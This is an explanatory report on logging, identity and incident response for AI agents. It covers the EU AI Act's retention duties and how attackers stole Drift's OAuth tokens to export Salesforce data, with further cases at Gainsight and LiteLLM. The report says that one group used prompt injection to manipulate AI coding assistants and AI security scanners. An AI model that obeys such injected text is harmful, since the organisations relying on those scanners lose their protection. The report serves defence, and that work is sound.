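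In the same survey, 53% of respondents said they log agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token, a kind of password for software. If an agent at the retailer used such a token to delete a production database, the log would name the developer, and investigators would first have to work out whether the developer or an agent had done it. Cancelling the token would stop the agent but also interrupt the developer's work. Respondents took 2.5 days on average to cancel or replace compromised credentials of this kind. Giving each agent its own identity, as Google's Agent Identity and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID do, avoids both problems if the agent uses that identity to log in.

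Only 36% of respondents said they could monitor AI's behaviour in production, and 30% said they could detect prompt injection. Yet 97% were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and supply chain.

Palo Alto Networks sells products for most of these problems and benefits from alarming figures. With 2,800 respondents, a random sample would have a sampling error of only about two percentage points, so the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions matter more. The answers are also self-assessments, and the 30% may even be too high because a company that has bought a filter may assume it detects prompt injection without having tested it. The questions about agents centre on software development, so the 53% is a better guide to coding agents than to customer-service agents like the retailer's.

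### The EU's duty to keep logs

Article 26(6) of the EU's AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data-protection laws, provide otherwise. The retailer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants for its German shops would be.

The duty doesn't apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) covers the change.

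The Act limits the duty to logs that are under the user's control. A separate article requires the system's provider to keep the logs that it controls, also for at least six months. Together, the two rules should cover every log, but it could be disputed who controls a log that the vendor stores and the customer can download. On a cautious reading, a customer who can retrieve a log should make sure it is kept for six months. Anthropic leaves it to the customer's legal staff to decide whether its records satisfy a particular law.

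Some of the vendors' time limits are too short. Anthropic's audit log export covers 180 days, but six calendar months always have at least 181, so a company that exported the log twice a year would lose at least a day each time. A 30-day retention period for transcripts is far too short unless the company copies them to its own archive first. The same applies to organisations set up for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, because Anthropic keeps transcripts from their employees' computers for at most 30 days.

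The retailer's responsibility for the logs is clearer when it calls a model endpoint directly. Bedrock's logs go into the retailer's own AWS account, so the retailer controls them, can choose how long to keep them, and is at fault if it never turned them on.

A duty to keep logs also doesn't cover events that the system never recorded. If Copilot Studio fails to log that someone removed an agent's login, neither Microsoft nor the customer has a record to keep. The Act does require providers to ensure that high-risk systems can record events automatically. But a company that builds its own hiring agent in Copilot Studio, or adapts a general assistant for hiring, may count as the provider. It would then be responsible for logs that Microsoft's software produces, so it should test them before relying on them.

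### Employees' privacy and vendors' secrets

The fullest records are also the most intrusive. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts, and by default it keeps those from employees' computers for six years. If an employee asked Cowork for help with a complaint about a manager, the company's reviewers could read the transcript. Even telemetry without text always includes the paths of connected folders, and a folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" could reveal planned job cuts.

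A retailer with German staff would also have to involve its works council, if it has one, because German law gives works councils a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. Data-protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's minimum retention period, so the retailer can't use the Act as a general justification for keeping everything.

Detailed records can also cause problems in lawsuits. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened certain files, the other side may demand them. A company can address this risk by settling retention periods with its lawyers, but a complete log is still worth having because the company may one day need to prove which files a thief did not read.

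Vendors have reason to withhold an agent's standing instructions, since a competitor could copy them and an attacker could study them for weaknesses. But if the vendor changed those instructions on Tuesday and the agent began sending unwanted emails on Wednesday, the customer couldn't see the connection in the transcript. A version number for the instructions would let customers see that they had changed without seeing the text. The missing model reasoning matters less, because such reasoning is weak evidence of why an agent acted, as Microsoft's blind-copy example showed.

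Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a record that eligible customers receive when an Anthropic employee views their prompts or the model's replies. The record gives the employee's team and reason for access but never their name. In a beta feature, Anthropic also adds each event to a signed log that can only grow, so customers can check that nobody has altered it. The service covers requests to Anthropic's own API but excludes Cowork, Bedrock, Foundry and the version of Claude that Google manages. A company can read its employees' Cowork sessions, but this service won't tell it when Anthropic's staff view them.

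The retailer could treat its own staff similarly, collecting events without text for everyone and letting reviewers open transcripts only for a named incident and with a second person's approval. The Activity Feed records when someone reads transcripts through the Compliance API, so a works council or data-protection officer could check those records against the list of approved incidents.

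## The 2025 theft of customer data through the Drift chat agent

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials and never talks to it won't appear in records of the agent's conversations. This happened in August 2025 to companies that used Drift, an AI chat agent that answers visitors on a company's website. Salesloft, which makes sales software, had bought Drift the year before, according to The Record. Attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems and used them to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts.

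The attackers sent their requests straight to Salesforce. They didn't use the chatbot or plant instructions to deceive a model, so a content filter on the chat or a rule on the agent's tool calls would have had nothing to check. Drift was valuable to them because its customers had connected it to their data. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* shows that in the same month Salesforce made its own agents ask for confirmation before actions such as resetting a password, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. That was a sensible precaution against a different kind of attack.

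### The tokens that Drift held

Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one application use another on someone's behalf without knowing their password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an administrator opens Drift's settings, chooses Salesforce, logs in there and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues an access token, a string of characters that Drift sends with each request in place of a password. When the access token expires, Drift uses a refresh token to get a new one.

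Drift has to store these tokens because it talks to visitors when nobody at the customer is logged in. Storing a token is safer than storing a password, since the customer can revoke Drift's access without affecting anyone else's. But anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, and Salesloft held tokens for hundreds of companies.

Requests made with a stolen token appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that the customer had approved. The attackers counted the customer's accounts and support cases, read some records and then exported the rest, all through Salesforce's standard interfaces. The requests were unusual only because they came from internet addresses that Drift didn't use and, in some cases, from software that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher".

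### From GitHub to Salesforce

The attackers began at Salesloft, months before they accessed any customer's data. Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the first suspicious activity to 22 March 2025. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' tokens.

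Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account. CyberScoop noted the omission in September, and Salesloft's later summary of the finished investigation doesn't explain it either. Salesloft stopped allowing access to GitHub through personal access tokens and outside collaborators, which may be a clue.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Google's threat intelligence group date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The group, which tracks the attackers as UNC6395, believes they mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

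Cloudflare (2025), which runs a large internet network and used Drift on its website, has published the most detailed account from a customer. All times are in UTC:

- On 12 August at 22:14, the attackers logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed the kinds of data in it.
- On 13 and 14 August, they read some support cases and studied how Cloudflare handled them. They also looked up Salesforce's limits on requests.
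- On 16 August, after almost two days without activity, they counted the cases.
- On 17 August at 11:11, they switched to a new address and started a bulk export. It took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and they deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

The export contained customers' contact details and the text of support cases, but no attachments. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted secrets into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) reports a similar loss of business contacts, sales records and basic support cases.

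Google's group knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations (The Hacker News, 2025). By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later article (The Hacker News, 2025). The true number of victims probably lies between the two figures, because many companies never disclose a breach and the larger figure may include some from which the attackers got nothing.

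### What customers could see

| Stage | Who held the evidence | What a customer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Salesloft's code, March to June | Salesloft and GitHub | Nothing |
| Theft of tokens from Drift's AWS environment | Salesloft and AWS | Nothing, even if the customer also used AWS |
| Queries and exports, 8 to 18 August | Salesforce | Logins, addresses and some activity, if it checked the logs |
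| Any later use of stolen keys | Whichever service the key opened | A request with a valid key |

During the first two stages, a customer depended on Salesloft to notice the intrusion. Salesloft improved its logging afterwards.

In the third stage, the evidence was in Salesforce's logs. Deleting the export job removed its main record, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what remained. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to ask Salesforce's support staff for the exact queries, so a customer investigating alone might have had an incomplete account of the attack.

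A customer's own cloud would have shown evidence of the attack only if the attackers used a stolen key there. Cloudflare had one such sign on 9 August, when the attackers tested an invalid Cloudflare API token three days before entering its Salesforce account. Cloudflare doesn't know where they got the token, and a single failed request would have been easy to overlook.

Most customers learned of the theft from someone else. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export. Salesforce contacted Proofpoint only after disabling Drift across its whole platform, according to Proofpoint's *Salesloft Drift Supply Chain Incident Response*. Elastic, a software company, was not notified but checked its systems and found that Drift's email connection had exposed one of its mailboxes.

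A company could also lose a secret without using Drift. Suppose the retailer had pasted a Cloudflare API token into a support request. The token would have been stored in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, where anyone with Drift's credentials could read it. The retailer would not have listed Drift among its own suppliers, and would have learned of the theft on 2 September, when Cloudflare told its affected customers.

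### How Salesloft and Salesforce cut off access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This cut off the attackers' access, but they had already taken Cloudflare's data on 17 August, and the last known theft was on 18 August.

Salesloft's first notice also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This was risky in hindsight because Salesloft didn't yet know how the attackers had got the tokens. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so a customer that followed the advice might have given Drift a new token while the attackers still had access. There is no evidence that they stole tokens a second time.

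Salesloft said at first that the problem affected only customers who used Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's group reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. It now advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen.

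Salesforce had disabled Drift by 27 August, and the next day it cut off all of Salesloft's products. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that Salesforce restored everything except Drift on 7 September. Users of Salesloft's main product therefore lost their connection to Salesforce for about ten days as a precaution, and Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in that product. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

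The vendor, the platform that issued the tokens and the customer could therefore each end the access. The vendor and the platform could revoke access for all customers at once, but only where it relied on OAuth tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and they had to cancel those keys themselves at each service.

### Which measures would have limited the harm

**Address restrictions** have the best evidence, because one stopped the attackers at Okta. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes how they tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved IP addresses. Okta sells identity products, but this setting is a Salesforce feature. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift's IP addresses were available before the attack, so other customers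 could have set the same restriction.

Address restrictions are an incomplete defence. The attackers had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have been able to send requests from an approved address, but they had little reason to try when hundreds of other companies were less protected. Okta also says many software vendors don't offer these restrictions.

Where the restrictions exist, customers often loosen them because a connection breaks when a vendor changes its IP addresses. The setup guide from Limio, another vendor that connects to Salesforce, says that many integrations either relax the restrictions or exempt refresh tokens from them. The Drift attackers had refresh tokens, so the exemption would probably have let them in.

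If the retailer runs an agent itself, the retailer could set Salesforce to accept requests from the agent's account only when they come from the address of the retailer's gateway. A stolen token would then not work from any other address, and the agent couldn't use its Salesforce account to bypass the gateway.

**Narrower permissions** would have reduced the amount of data stolen. If a chat agent only creates new support cases, its account doesn't need permission to read old ones. Without that permission, a thief with the agent's token couldn't have exported them. Cloudflare now recommends giving each outside application the least access it needs and never connecting a vendor through an administrator's account. The retailer's agent has to read orders, though, so a thief with its token could still read them.

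Removing secrets from support cases would have helped even if permissions had stayed broad. Cloudflare wrote software to find keys in the stolen text, and a company could run the same kind of scan on its support cases every night.

**Shorter-lived access tokens** would probably have helped little. The export took under four minutes, so a token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough, and the attackers could have used the refresh token to get another. Replacing the refresh token regularly is more useful. Cloudflare now replaces its integrations' secrets every week. The attackers first logged in 4.54 days before they exported Cloudflare's data, so a weekly replacement on a random schedule would have had a 65% chance (4.54 ÷ 7) of interrupting them, though they might have worked faster or taken the new token from Drift as well.

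Okta also recommends binding each token to the program that requested it, as Google does with its Agent Identity. This works only if attackers can't also copy the secret key the program uses to prove its identity, and these attackers had already taken other secrets from Salesloft.

An alert triggered by the volume of the final export would have come too late to stop it, unless Salesforce or the customer's software could cut off the connection automatically. An alert on the attackers' 13 August query, which returned an unusually large amount of data, would have come more than three days before the export. An alert on the first login from an unknown address would have given Cloudflare another day. Either of these earlier alerts would also have told Cloudflare about the intrusion well before 23 August, but only if someone had recognised the alert as serious. The login alert on 12 August would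 have shown only an approved application connecting from a new address.

**A list of connected agents** wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the victims had approved Drift and it would have been on the list. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) announced that from September the company would block most users from applications that an administrator hadn't installed, which makes such a list more complete.

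The list is most useful after a theft. Google's group told customers to look up Drift's other connections on its settings page, and then Salesloft took Drift offline. Customers that hadn't already copied those details could no longer look them up when they needed to find and cancel their API keys. The retailer should keep its own list of outside agents, with the systems each one connects to, the type of credential it uses and where to revoke it.

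### Repeats of the same pattern

Any product with the same tokens would have served the attackers as well as a chat agent, and the same kind of theft has since happened through other applications. In late October 2025, attackers compromised Gainsight, a customer-management product, and used its tokens on its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta, whose restrictions protected it again, says more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the company disabled another application, Klue Battlecards, on 17 June 2026 after detecting unusual activity.

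Attackers again used an AI vendor to reach another company's systems in early 2026. According to Trend Micro, malware infected the AI company Context.ai around February, and attackers used its Google Workspace OAuth tokens to reach internal systems at Vercel. They exposed settings, which often contain secrets, for a reportedly limited number of Vercel customers' projects.

### The LiteLLM thefts of 2026

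In March 2026, attackers stole credentials for AI services from customers' own machines instead of from a vendor. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application call models from many providers, so it often holds keys for all of them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that on 24 March someone published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. The code searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

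LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes the campaign to UNC6780, also known as TeamPCP, and says the group made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files from the campaign, which point to possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* instead describes the 434,000 as potentially exposed software pipelines. CloudSEK says the figure isn't a count of victims.

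This attack would have been easier for the retailer to detect than the Drift attack, because the malicious version and its outgoing traffic would have been on the retailer's own machines. Ending it would have been harder, because no vendor could revoke all the credentials at once. The retailer would have had to replace its AWS key at AWS, its Google key at Google and each database password separately.

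Trend Micro says the campaign didn't specifically target AI and reached LiteLLM through developers' tools. But unlike the Drift attackers, UNC6780 deceived models in some of its attacks, using prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and AI security scanners, according to Mandiant. LiteLLM's account of the March theft doesn't involve a deceived model.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe in March because the image specified exact versions of the software it used. LiteLLM then tightened its release process and began signing its images so customers could check where the images came from. On 21 October, attackers compromised that process too. LiteLLM says its own system built, signed and published version 1.107.0 with credential-stealing malware, both on PyPI and as a container image. Customers who checked the signature would therefore have found it valid.

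LiteLLM withdrew the October release the same day, so a company that waits a few days before installing new versions would have avoided both thefts. But the same delay would leave it exposed for longer to any serious flaw that a new version fixes.
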